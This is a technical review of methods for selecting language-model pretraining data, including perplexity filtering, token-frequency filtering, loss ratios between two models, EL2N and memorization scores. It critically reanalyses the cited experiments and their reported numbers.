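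The sources of the selected text support this reading. On the Pile, the shares of its two main web collections, Pile-CC and OpenWebText2, nearly doubled. The shares of PubMed Central (biomedical papers), arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science papers) and GitHub (program code) each fell by at least two-thirds.

These ratios imply how much of each source survived. When half of a pool remains, a source can at most double its share, and only if all its text survives, so almost all the web text must have been in the high-perplexity half. If a source's share falls to a third, only a sixth of its text remains, so at least five sixths of the papers and code were in the low-perplexity half. Papers and code are probably easy to predict token by token because they contain so much text with a fixed form, such as citations, formulas, indentation and repeated variable names.

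On the Pile, keeping the highest-perplexity half was therefore close to selecting text by source. The lowest-perplexity half, by contrast, was mostly specialised text with very little from the web, and the model trained on it did badly on a test suite that mostly covers general knowledge and everyday language.

Such a shift can only be small in Dolma, because its web share could rise from 81.31% to at most 100%, a factor of 1.23. Selection there has to work mainly by choosing among web pages, and the middle rule avoids the most and least predictable of them.

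### How far the change of sources explains the gain

A direct test would train a model on a random half of the Pile with the same share of each source as the selected half. If that model did as well as one trained on the selected half, scoring individual documents would have added nothing. Ankner and colleagues report no such control, so the evidence has to come from other experiments.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, changed the Pile's mix of sources without selecting individual documents. They trained a small reference model, then a second small model whose training shifted weight towards sources with a high excess loss, meaning the second model's loss minus the reference model's. A source has a high excess loss when the reference model predicts it well but the model in training doesn't yet. The resulting weights moved the mix in much the same direction as selection by perplexity:

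| Source | Original share | New share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWebText2 (web) | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| arXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix scored 6.5 points higher than the baseline on average across five one-shot tasks (one solved example in the prompt), and matched the baseline in 2.6 times fewer steps. The size of this gain can't be compared with that of Ankner and colleagues, because the tasks, scoring and model all differ. But it shows that shifting from papers and code to web text can produce a large benefit on its own.

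*RegMix* (2024) describes models trained on 25 billion tokens from the Pile in varying mixtures. Loss on the web text in Pile-CC tracked performance on most benchmarks more closely than loss on any other source, including Wikipedia. Extra web text therefore seems to help on the usual benchmarks, regardless of how it is selected.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) ran the missing control for two quality classifiers. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections, and measured the mix each classifier selected. Then they drew random pages in the same proportions and trained billion-parameter models on them.

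| Training text | Average accuracy | Share of the classifier's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected pool | 51.6 | |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2 | 100% |
| Random pages in the same mix | 53.8 | 84% |
| DCLM classifier | 55.1 | 100% |
| Random pages in the same mix | 52.8 | 35% |

The mix accounts for most of one gain and about a third of the other. Neither share applies to perplexity, but the difference between them is a good reason not to assume that a filter works by judging individual documents.

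On the Pile, the change of sources probably explains most of the gain. Selection separated web text from papers and code almost completely, and reweighting the sources helps even without scoring individual documents. On Dolma, a shift between the broad sources can't explain much of the gain. The topics and formats within its web text may also have shifted, but nobody has measured this for perplexity-based selection. The fall in symbolic problem solving is also consistent with a change of sources, since papers and code contain most of the formulas and algorithms.

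A developer who wants to keep those abilities can fix the share of each kind of text and select only within each kind. Wettig and colleagues did this with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, using proportions of topics and formats tuned for two benchmarks, and average accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.2. The same precaution would make sense with perplexity, especially on a corpus as mixed as the Pile.

### Token frequencies as a cheap approximation

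*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* replaces the neural reference model with token counts. The method has three steps:

1. Count how often each token occurs in the pool, and divide by the total number of tokens.
2. For each document, compute the mean of the logarithm of its tokens' frequencies, and the standard deviation of the frequencies themselves.
3. Discard the documents that are furthest from the pool's median on either measure.

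The reasoning is that normal prose mixes very common words, such as "the" and "is", with rarer content words in a fairly steady proportion. The mean frequency is unusually high for a page of line breaks, which are among the most common tokens, and unusually low for a page in a language that is rare in the pool. Lists of nouns without sentences tend to have an unusual standard deviation. When each measure was used to discard a tenth of a Dolma sample, nearly half of the documents discarded by perplexity were also discarded by mean frequency.

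The experiments use a 6.3-billion-token version of Dolma and keep half of it. The perplexity rule again keeps the middle half. Scores are normalised averages over 20 benchmarks from the suite that Ankner and colleagues used.

| Selection | 1.5B, average | 1.5B, symbolic | 137M, average | 137M, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 5.78 | 13.22 | 4.96 | 12.83 |
| fastText classifier | 7.09 | 11.93 | 5.39 | 12.31 |
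| DSIR | 7.56 | 12.67 | 5.60 | 11.60 |
| Perplexity | 8.22 | 7.91 | 5.26 | 7.84 |
| Token frequency | 9.20 | 11.13 | 6.65 | 11.21 |

Token frequency has the best average at both model sizes, and its scoring took 15 minutes, compared with 216 GPU hours for perplexity. At 1.5 billion parameters, its lead over perplexity comes from language understanding and symbolic problem solving, while perplexity is slightly ahead in the other three categories. Perplexity also scores below DSIR at the smaller size. Perplexity's losses on symbolic tasks, about five points at both sizes, are much larger than those reported by Ankner and colleagues.

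The comparison may put perplexity at a disadvantage. The reference model trained on only 3 billion tokens, against 26 billion in the experiments of Ankner and colleagues. The final models trained on about 6 billion, so most of their scores are close to guessing. Token frequency kept its advantage over perplexity when the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one trained on up to 12 billion tokens. It also did better on the Pile's GitHub text, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 9.51 over six symbolic tasks without selection, 11.21 with perplexity and 12.03 with token frequency.

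The method ignores word order, so shuffling all the words in a document changes neither measure, whereas perplexity would rise sharply. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* acknowledges that nonsense with a normal balance of words can pass, and presents the method only as a way to remove noise. Removing noise may be most of what selection has to do in a messy web corpus, but it probably isn't enough in a clean one.

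### Comparing the losses of two models

High perplexity can mean that a text is difficult but learnable, or that no model could predict it. Comparing two models helps tell these cases apart. The losses below are invented and are in bits per token.

| Text | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.07 |
| Random product codes | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
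| Chemistry textbook | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 1.74 |

The smaller model's perplexity is highest on the product codes, lower on the textbook and lowest on the cookie notice. The textbook has the largest difference between the two models, because it contains patterns that only the larger model has learned.

Li and colleagues score documents by the ratio of perplexities. This ratio equals 2 to the power of the difference in loss, so the ratio and the difference rank documents identically. They justify the score with earlier findings that extra parameters reduce the loss faster on cleaner corpora. Those findings concern whole corpora, and applying them to single documents is the weakest part of the argument.

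To test the score, they used GPT-2 models with 124 and 774 million parameters, kept 70% of a Common Crawl pool, and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. Average zero-shot accuracy was 48.18 with random selection, 50.15 with the middle 70% by perplexity, and 51.27 with the highest ratios. Much of the lead over perplexity seems to depend on what the two scoring models were trained on. GPT-2 was trained on WebText, a collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users. Scoring models trained on Wikipedia gave 51.12, but those trained on unfiltered Common Crawl gave 50.30, only 0.15 points above plain perplexity. Although the ratio needs no explicit target set, it apparently works better when the scoring models are trained on clean text.

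Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Curriculum*, subtract the larger model's perplexity from the smaller model's and divide the difference by the smaller model's perplexity. This score is 1 minus the inverse of the ratio that Li and colleagues use, so it ranks documents identically for the same two models. Zhang and colleagues keep every document, divide the corpus into two halves by the score, and gradually shift training from mostly low-difference text to mostly high-difference text. They reason that a model early in training resembles a small one and can't yet learn much from text that only a larger model predicts well.

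For a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, this order gave an average accuracy of 54.7, against 53.5 for random order. The same schedule with plain perplexity gave 53.2, and its reverse gave 53.9. Sorting the whole corpus strictly by perplexity, in either direction, lowered the average to about 46, perhaps because each batch then contained very similar texts.

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of Chinese and English, reordering the data raised the average benchmark score from 50.8 to 54.9. Nearly all of that gain came from three sets of four-option exam questions. The baseline scored 27 to 28% on these, barely above guessing, and the reordered model scored about 36%. The other four benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 2.1 points. The larger gain may therefore come more from the new order helping the model start answering exam questions sooner than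 from a general improvement.

The difference between two models' losses can also measure how similar a document is to target text. *CoLoR-Filter* (2024) fine-tunes a copy of a model on target text, then subtracts the original model's loss on each document from the copy's. It keeps the documents with the lowest scores, which are those whose loss fell most or rose least after fine-tuning. On C4 the average loss rose, as expected after training on narrower text. The method resembles the Wikipedia method but corrects for how predictable a document is in general. A cookie notice has low perplexity under both models, so its score is near zero and it gains no advantage from being easy to predict.

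## EL2N: the size of a model's prediction error

Perplexity uses only the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that occur in the text. EL2N also depends on how the model spreads the rest of its probability over the wrong answers. Paul and colleagues derived EL2N by asking how much one labelled image can affect a training step.

### From one training step to an error vector

At each step, the training program computes a gradient for every example in the batch. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives how fast the loss on that example would change if the parameter changed. The program adds up these gradients, multiplies the sum by the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the parameters. The argument then runs as follows:

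1. Take any other example and call its gradient g\*. A small step changes the loss on it by about −η g\* · (g₁ + g₂ + …), where g₁, g₂ and so on are the gradients of the examples in the batch, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.
2. Without example j in the batch, the term −η g\* · gⱼ disappears from that change.
3. The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the missing term is at most η‖g\*‖ × ‖gⱼ‖, where the double bars stand for length.
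4. The factor η‖g\*‖ doesn't depend on which example the batch lacks. Ranking examples by ‖gⱼ‖ therefore ranks them by the most they could matter to any other example.

Paul and colleagues call the average of ‖gⱼ‖ over several training runs the GraNd score, short for gradient norm. It is an upper limit on an example's effect in a single training step. They note that examples with large gradients may cancel one another out and contribute little. The effect can be harmful or helpful, since a wrongly labelled picture can have a very large gradient.

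Computing a separate gradient for every example is expensive, and EL2N is a shortcut. A classifier has one output unit for each class, and a function called softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. Let pₖ be the predicted probability of class k, let yₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let ψₖ be the gradient of output unit k. Then

g = (p₁ − y₁)ψ₁ + (p₂ − y₂)ψ₂ + … + (p_K − y_K)ψ_K

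If the vectors ψₖ are roughly at right angles to one another, and all have about the same length s for every class and every image, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖g‖ ≈ s × √[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_K − y_K)²]

The constant s doesn't affect the ranking, so EL2N leaves it out and averages the length of the error vector over several training runs. Suppose a network gives a picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for ship. If the label is cat, the errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the length is 0.37. If the label is ship, the errors are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, and the length is 1.16.

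Paul and colleagues rely on earlier measurements in image classifiers to support the assumption of right angles. Their own experiments suggest that the approximation becomes accurate after a few passes over the data. EL2N was even better than GraNd at identifying which images to drop, so its usefulness may not depend entirely on the derivation.

### Dropping images from CIFAR

Paul and colleagues trained ten networks, averaged each image's EL2N scores across them after 20 of 200 passes through the data, dropped the lowest-scoring images, and trained new networks on the rest. They could drop half of CIFAR-10, or a quarter of CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, without losing accuracy. The new networks took the same number of training steps whatever the size of the subset, so a network trained on half the images saw each one about 400 times. The experiments therefore show that many images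 were redundant, but not that dropping them shortens training.

The ranking seems to depend more on the dataset than on the network. Scores from one type of network worked equally well for choosing images to train another, and so did scores from the trial runs of a hyperparameter search. Paul and colleagues also tried scores that ignore the label, such as the distance between the network's prediction and a uniform distribution over all classes, but none did significantly better than random selection.

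Keeping only the images with the largest errors stopped working when the subset was very small, and accuracy fell sharply. Paul and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, because a subset of only the hardest images can miss whole groups that appear in the test set. Typical pictures taken from ordinary angles had the lowest scores, while the highest-scoring images were blurry, taken from odd angles, set against strange backgrounds or wrongly labeled.

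To test whether the highest-scoring images were worth keeping, Paul and colleagues trained on a window containing 40% of CIFAR-10 and moved it up the ranking. Accuracy rose until the window reached the 500 or so highest-scoring images, about 1% of the set, and then fell. When they scrambled a tenth of the labels, the best window ended further from the top. With clean labels and half of the images kept, leaving out the highest-scoring images no longer helped. Whether to keep these images therefore depends on how noisy the labels are and how much data is kept. Paul and colleagues recommend choosing the window's two ends by testing on held-out data, which takes little compute for small images but would require many training runs for a language model.

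### The results that came from a software bug

The first version of the work made a more surprising claim. It reported that GraNd scores from untrained networks, with random parameters, could already pick out a good subset. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, tested this after noticing that such scores might have a simple explanation. In a classifier with a single layer, the length of the gradient is exactly

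‖g‖ = ‖p − y‖ × ‖x‖

where x is the list of pixel values. Before training, the first factor should be about the same for every image, so GraNd should rank images by the length of x, which nobody needs a network to compute. The two rankings did agree closely in real networks, but neither selected images better than chance.

Kirsch traced the original result to a bug in Flax, the software library that Paul and colleagues had used. Flax's function for loading a saved network treated step 0 as if no step had been given and loaded the most recent network instead, so the scores "at initialization" had come from trained networks. Flax's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues didn't know about it and had not rerun the experiments. They withdrew these results in a corrected version published in March 2023, although its closing discussion still includes the claim that the scores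 work "sometimes even at initialization".

Kirsch reproduced the EL2N results with an updated copy of the original code, and again with a different program that trains a network in only 12 passes and computes the scores after the first pass.

### From one label to thousands of tokens

With the next token as the label, Marion and colleagues compute an error vector at each position in a text and average the lengths:

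EL2N(text) = (‖p₁ − y₁‖ + ‖p₂ − y₂‖ + … + ‖p_T − y_T‖) / T

Here T is the number of tokens, pₜ is the list of predicted probabilities at position t, and yₜ is a list with a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The vocabulary has 51,200 tokens, so each error vector pₜ − yₜ has 51,200 entries. Kirsch's formula for EL2N squares the length of this vector. Squaring doesn't change how one network ranks single images, but averaging the squared lengths over a text can rank documents differently from averaging the lengths.

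If the model gives the correct token a probability of q, the length of the error vector is

‖p − y‖ = √[(1 − q)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all wrong tokens]

When the model spreads the remaining probability thinly over thousands of tokens, the sum is close to zero and the length is about 1 − q. When it puts all of the remainder on one wrong token, the length is √2 × (1 − q). The loss in the table uses natural logarithms.

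| Probability of the correct token | Loss | EL2N, rest spread thinly | EL2N, rest on one wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

EL2N can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. When the probability of the correct next token falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles but EL2N rises by only about 1%. A few very improbable tokens therefore can't dominate a document's EL2N score as they can its perplexity, and moderate uncertainty throughout the document counts for more. Suppose one text has nine tokens with a probability of 0.9 and a misprint with a probability of 0.0001, and another has ten tokens with a probability of 0.5. The first has the higher perplexity (2.8 against 2.0), but the second has the higher EL2N (at least 0.50 against at most 0.27).

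Unlike loss, EL2N also separates open-ended text from confident mistakes. *Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes three situations in which the correct token gets the same low probability. Many other words may fit equally well, the model may have barely begun training, or the model may be sure of a different word because the text contains an error. The loss is the same in all three cases, but only the third gives an error vector much longer than 1.

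They used this to ignore tokens with long error vectors during training. A GPT-2 Large model trained from scratch in the ordinary way on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, reached a held-out perplexity of 25.88. Perplexity fell to 24.64 when they left out a fixed share of the text with the highest loss, to 24.50 when they left out a fixed share of tokens with the longest error vectors, and to 24.30 when they used a fixed cut-off on error length instead. Most of the gain came from ignoring badly predicted text, and using error length instead of loss added little. The difference between the two methods was larger in translation. When they discarded 60% of the sentences, selection by error length scored 0.88 points above selection by loss on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and 2.43 points above random selection.

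Translation examples are more like labelled images than web pages are, because the source sentence largely determines the correct translation. These experiments also discard the highest-scoring examples, whereas the main rule for images keeps them.

### Where the image argument fits text badly

A picture of a cat usually has one correct label, but a sentence can often continue in many ways. If n next words are equally likely, a perfect model gives each a probability of 1/n, and its EL2N is √(1 − 1/n) whichever word occurs. With ten possible words, EL2N is 0.95, and further training cannot reduce it. A large error after several training passes suggests that an image is unusual or wrongly labelled, but for text it may only mean that many words could have come next.

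The same formula gives almost 1.00 for a random code in which each token could be any of a thousand. The code still scores higher than the open-ended prose, but by so little that a few confident mistakes by the model on the prose would reverse the order. Perplexity would be 10 for the prose and 1,000 for the code.

The derivation is also weaker for examples with thousands of tokens. A text's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which can point in different directions and partly cancel. The average size of the token gradients is only an upper limit on the size of the text's gradient, so two texts with the same EL2N could affect training by quite different amounts.

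The assumption about right angles is harder to justify when the vocabulary is large. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between "big" and "large", and the next word in the text is "big". EL2N is then 0.71, a fairly large error. But if the output units for the two words respond in nearly the same way to changes in the earlier layers, the two halves of the error nearly cancel there, and the text has little influence on those layers. Measurements on classifiers with a few distinct classes don't rule this out.

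The number of passes over the training data also differs. Paul and colleagues computed their main scores with networks that had trained on every CIFAR image 20 times, so a large error marked an image that the network had repeatedly failed to learn. Marion and colleagues scored text with reference models that had not completed one pass over their own training data, which did not overlap with the pool. Their scores therefore reflect how hard unseen text is to predict, which is much closer to what perplexity measures.

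### Early scores in fine-tuning

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2022), in *BERT on a Data Diet*, were the first to apply GraNd and EL2N to language. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters, on two classification tasks. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the AG News task is to identify the topic of a news story. They averaged each example's scores over five runs and kept the highest-scoring examples.

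Scores from early in the first pass were unreliable, and training on the examples they selected could give lower accuracy than training on a random selection. On MNLI, the early selections had a very uneven mix of the three labels, probably because BERT's new output layer starts with random parameters and at first favours some labels, so examples with the other labels get large errors. AG News gave usable scores after about 500 steps, but MNLI took longer. Fayyaz and colleagues recommend at least one full pass, which was 3,750 steps for AG News and 12,272 for MNLI. The 20 passes over CIFAR-10 came to about 7,800 steps, so the number of steps may be a better guide than the number of passes to when the scores become useful.

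Even after a full pass, EL2N was a weaker filter on these text datasets than on images. Every subset of the highest-scoring examples gave lower accuracy than the full dataset. On MNLI, these subsets did worse than random ones until they reached 60% of the data, but on AG News even small ones beat random selection.

Labelling errors explain part of this. The AG News example with the highest score was a story about the rapper Snoop Dogg joining a football practice, labelled as business. BERT predicted sports, and the score was 1.413, almost the maximum. Another high-scoring example was a report of a kidnapped CNN producer, labelled as sports. When Fayyaz and colleagues trained on the top 70% of MNLI with the highest-scoring 4% removed, accuracy was higher than with the full dataset. On AG News, removing the highest-scoring examples also helped, but accuracy only matched that of the full dataset.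 These results agree with the CIFAR experiments on noisy labels, and suggest that the highest-scoring examples should be checked first when applying EL2N to a new dataset.

Averaging over many runs may be less necessary for text. Scores from a single run had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the average of all five runs, and the average of two runs had a correlation of 0.97. Both figures are somewhat too high as measures of reliability, because the five-run average includes the runs it is compared with. *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (2023) extends the tests to SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, with added label errors, but it also uses a model that has already been pretrained.

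### Few tests in pretraining

Few studies have tested EL2N for choosing pretraining text. In the main one, Marion and colleagues found that it did about as well as random selection, measured by perplexity on held-out text. The closest later test, *Pruning DNA Sequence* (Satter, Islam and Islam, 2026), uses DNA. It trains models to predict hidden pieces of genetic sequences and, after each pass, drops the sequences that the model already predicts well. Its main score is the share of hidden pieces that the model gets right, and it also tests EL2N as a replacement for that score.

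The table gives results for a 117-million-parameter model on the human genome. The benchmark scores were measured after fine-tuning and are correlations between predictions and correct labels, multiplied by 100.

| Selection score | Processing avoided | GUE benchmark | NT-18 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.6 | 64.1 |
| Accuracy | 18% | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| EL2N | 15% | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| Accuracy | 46% | 65.2 | 63.2 |
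| EL2N | 44% | 65.0 | 63.0 |

Satter and colleagues conclude that accuracy has a small but consistent advantage, but these closest matches are less clear. At the smaller saving, each score does better on one benchmark. At the larger saving, the 0.2-point differences are well within the variation between runs (standard deviation up to 0.6). They ran random controls for other combinations of model and corpus but not for this one, so the comparison doesn't show that EL2N did better than chance.

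The method also needs at least one complete pass through the data before it can drop anything, and training this model took 32. Satter and colleagues say the method would need changes for training that goes through the data only once, which is close to how developers train many large language models.

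## Perplexity, EL2N and memorization in the same experiment

Marion and colleagues tested perplexity, EL2N and memorization on the same pool of pretraining text. Perplexity did best only when a model with 52 billion parameters computed it. With small reference models, EL2N seems to have done slightly better. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion, which was that perplexity was the best of the three scores and that the other two did about as well as random selection.

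### The design

The starting pool had 7.6 billion tokens, about a fifth of the May 2022 Common Crawl release. Filters had already removed repetitive documents, documents with many special characters, and explicit or toxic text. Marion and colleagues ranked the pool's 2,048-token pieces by each score and kept the top, middle or bottom 10, 30, 50 or 70%. Each combination required its own final model, so most of these models had only 124 million parameters. The main measure was perplexity on 266 million held-out tokens from the same release, filtered in the same way.

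The three scores did not come from the same reference models:

| Reference model | Text it had trained on | Scores computed |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, 250 steps | 1 billion tokens of Common Crawl | Perplexity, EL2N |
| 124 million, 1,000 steps | 4.2 billion tokens of Common Crawl | Perplexity, EL2N |
| 124 million, fully trained | Common Crawl, several passes | Perplexity |
| 124 million | English Wikipedia | Perplexity |
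| 124 million | The raw pool itself | Memorization |
| 6, 13 and 52 billion | Much larger web collections | Perplexity |

The three large models belonged to Cohere, the AI company whose research lab led the study.

A single piece can contain unrelated texts, which then receive one score together. Marion and colleagues show a sample in which an advertisement for 3D printing is followed directly by a news story about an Apple processor.

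### The memorization score

To compute the memorization score, a program gives the reference model the first 32 tokens of a piece. The model continues the text for another 32 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. The score is the share of these tokens that match the original at the same position:

memorization = matching tokens / 32

If 24 tokens match, the score is 0.75. Tokens must match by position, so a model that adds one extra word at the start and then reproduces the passage perfectly would score close to zero.

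The memorization score comes from research on how much of their training text models can recite, and its inventors did not propose it for selecting text. Marion and colleagues thought low scores might identify text that the model still needed to learn. The reference model must have trained on the pool, since the score would otherwise measure only how predictable the text is.

The memorization score ranks text crudely because it covers only 64 of a piece's 2,048 tokens, about 3%, and can take only 33 values. Millions of pieces therefore tie. Marion and colleagues left the lines for every tenth percentile off their plot of the scores because the lines overlapped. If, for example, 60% of the pieces scored zero, the bottom 10%, 30% and 50% would all be arbitrary selections from that group, and models trained on them should do about as well as models trained on random text. Ties may therefore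 explain much of the score's poor results.

### Results on held-out text

Marion and colleagues report most results as percentage differences between two runs. The table puts these on a common scale, where the model trained on the full pool has a perplexity of 100 and lower is better. It shows the best retention rule for each score.

| Selection score | Reference model | 50% kept | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
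| Perplexity | 52 billion | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| EL2N | 124 million | 100.4 | 101.3 |
| Memorization | 124 million | 100.8 | 100.8 |

Keeping the middle half of the pool, ranked by the 52-billion-parameter model's perplexity, lowered held-out perplexity by 0.97%, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. This method also beat random selection at every selection rate. The gains are small, since a 0.97% reduction in perplexity lowers the average loss by about 0.01 nats per token. EL2N did best when the middle half was kept, and memorization did best when the least memorized 70% was kept, but neither ever beat the full pool.

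The abstract concludes that "the majority of pretraining data can be removed while retaining performance". Most of that would hold even without a good score. EL2N and memorization performed close to random selection, so training on a random 50% or 30% of the pool probably raised the model's perplexity by only about 1% compared with training on the whole pool. Selecting text by perplexity instead improved performance slightly.

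The easiest text was a poor choice under all three scores, whether "easiest" meant the lowest perplexity, the lowest EL2N or the most memorization. Ankner and colleagues also got their worst benchmark results from low-perplexity text on both of their corpora, so this finding doesn't depend on using held-out perplexity as the measure.

The low-perplexity text selected with a larger model did even more harm. Printed samples suggest why. The three samples from the 52-billion-parameter model's lowest tenth are all legal text from websites, and two of them contain the same sentence about users keeping ownership of what they submit. The samples from the small Common Crawl model's lowest tenth advertise appliance rental, luxury apartments and a plumber. A large model can probably reproduce common legal clauses almost word for word, while a small one assigns its lowest perplexity to ordinary sales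 prose. Three samples per group are too few to establish this.

### Perplexity and EL2N with small reference models

The 52-billion-parameter model used to compute perplexity is about 420 times the size of the models used to compute EL2N, and it had been trained on far more text. Comparing the two sets of scores therefore tests the choice of reference model as much as the choice of metric.

A fairer comparison uses perplexity from a small model. Marion and colleagues report that the large model's scores led to a perplexity 2.2% lower than the best result from the 124-million-parameter reference models. That puts the best result for small-model perplexity at about 101.3 on the scale above, worse than both the full pool and EL2N's best result of 100.4.

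The EL2N scores came from a model stopped after 1,000 steps. Marion and colleagues found that perplexity from that checkpoint gave similar results to perplexity from the fully trained small model. In both cases, selecting text from the middle of the ranking worked best and selecting from the bottom worked worst. Perplexity would therefore probably not come out ahead if both scores used the same checkpoint.

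EL2N's lead over small-model perplexity is about 0.9%, nearly the same as the large model's lead over the full pool. None of these percentages comes with a standard deviation between training runs, so both leads could be partly due to chance. EL2N's lead also depends on the selection rate, because its result at 30% is no better than small-model perplexity's best result.

Marion and colleagues did not compute EL2N with the 52-billion-parameter model, which would be needed to separate the effect of the score from that of the reference model. They averaged EL2N over ten small models, as the original work on images recommends. Averaging made the results more regular and the harm from keeping only low-scoring text clearer, but it did not improve the best result.

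"When Less Is More" presents perplexity as a simple method that beats methods requiring more computation. Perplexity has the simpler formula, but running a 52-billion-parameter model over the pool takes about 42 times as much computation as running ten models with 124 million parameters each. A developer who already has the large model doesn't need to train it, but still has to run it over the pool.

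### Size, training text and training time of the reference model

Marion and colleagues got better results with larger reference models when they kept the middle or top of the perplexity ranking. With the two largest models, keeping the middle 30% or 50% worked better than keeping the middle 70%, so more text could be discarded without harm.

Size may not be the only cause. The 6-billion-parameter model differs from the small ones in its training text as well as its size, and the Cohere models' training text may have included some of the pool's pages. Comparisons among the three Cohere models are better evidence of the effect of size.

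Marion and colleagues tested whether the reference model's training text matters by comparing two models with 124 million parameters, one trained on Common Crawl and one on Wikipedia. Both gave their best results when they kept the middle 70% of the ranking, and the Wikipedia model's result there was 0.69% better. The Wikipedia model also gave a better result when they kept the top of the ranking. Its best result was still no lower than about 100.6 on the scale above, so it did not beat the full pool.

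In the older Wikipedia method, developers keep the pages with the lowest perplexity. In this experiment, pages in the middle of the perplexity range worked best even with a Wikipedia reference model, possibly because the held-out text was ordinary web text and training on encyclopedic pages would prepare a model poorly for it.

The reported size of the Wikipedia collection, 5.3 million tokens, seems too small and may be an error. A single training batch in these experiments contained 4.2 million tokens, and English Wikipedia has billions of words. If the number is right, the reference model must have trained on the same small set of pages many times, and the comparison is weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole.

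After the reference model had trained for 250 steps, its perplexity and EL2N scores were nearly useless, since it made little difference which part of the ranking was kept. After 1,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens, its perplexity scores worked about as well as those from the fully trained model. A team that trains its own small reference model to compute perplexity could therefore stop early.

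### Held-out perplexity and the fixed token budget

The held-out text came from the unselected pool, which puts models trained on selected text at a disadvantage and makes the large model's gain more convincing. The weaker results are harder to interpret because a corpus that raises held-out perplexity by 1% could still improve benchmark scores, and Marion and colleagues ran no few-shot or zero-shot benchmarks to check.

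The small final models also had the same token budget at every selection rate, so smaller selections meant more repetition:

| Share of the pool kept | Passes over the kept text |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 |
| 70% | 6.3 |
| 50% | 8.8 |
| 30% | 14.7 |
| 10% | 44 |

Two scores repeat data equally often at the same selection rate, but repetition affects comparisons between selection rates or with the full pool. The middle 30% selected with the large model beat the full pool even though its data was repeated more than three times as often. Its advantage might have been larger with fewer repeats.

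Repetition may also have hidden a benefit from small reference models. Ankner and colleagues shrank the pool of available text and found that selection helped only while the token budget was at most twice the size of the pool. They kept half the pool, so at that limit a model made four passes over the selected text. Marion and colleagues trained their small final models with a budget of 4.4 times the pool, more than twice that limit.

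### The larger final model

Marion and colleagues repeated the best method, which keeps text from the middle of the 52-billion-parameter model's perplexity ranking, with final models of 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity selection beat random selection at every selection rate, and its best result was 1.5% better than training on the full pool.

Some of the random subsets also beat the full pool. This is surprising because these models trained for about one pass over the full pool, so a model trained on a random half would have seen the same text twice instead of new text, and new text should be at least as useful. Chance variation between runs is the simplest explanation, and it would also make the 1.5% gain less certain. The comparison with random selection is stronger evidence because its result held at every rate.

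Marion and colleagues report that these runs used 7.6 billion tokens, or one pass, but the number of steps, batch size and sequence length they list multiply to about 15.3 billion. Either figure is small for the model's size, at 5 to 10 tokens per parameter. The small models were trained on about 270 tokens per parameter, so the two sets of runs differ greatly in this ratio as well as in model size.

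### The GLUE results

Marion and colleagues also fine-tuned the small final models on six GLUE tasks, with five runs per model. The table shows each method's best accuracy across the four selection rates. Its last column gives the range of standard deviations, in percentage points.

| Task | No selection | Random | Memorization | EL2N | Perplexity (52 billion) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
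| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 78.15 | 78.19 | 78.52 | **79.17** | 78.40 | 0.2–0.8 |
| MRPC (sentences with the same meaning) | 64.32 | 66.04 | 65.89 | **66.46** | 65.36 | 1.2–2.3 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 76.55 | 76.58 | 76.51 | **77.47** | 76.82 | 0.1–0.2 |
| QNLI (sentence answers a question) | 65.40 | 65.44 | 66.03 | **68.63** | 66.74 | 0.2–0.7 |
| RTE (one sentence implies another) | 49.69 | 51.33 | 50.39 | **51.95** | 51.17 | 0.7–2.8 |
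| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 51.56 | 50.62 | 54.38 | **55.31** | 53.44 | 1.2–6.7 |

EL2N has the highest score on every task, even though its reference model was far smaller than the one used for perplexity. But the paper's text reports the best results for memorization on SST-2 and WNLI, and for perplexity on QQP and QNLI. All four statements are correct if the EL2N rows are left out, so Marion and colleagues may have written the text before adding or replacing those rows.

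In July 2025, the preprint's only version was still the first, from 8 September 2023, so no revision had resolved the mismatch. The abstract for NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference, doesn't resolve it either, and repeats that perplexity outperformed the other scores.

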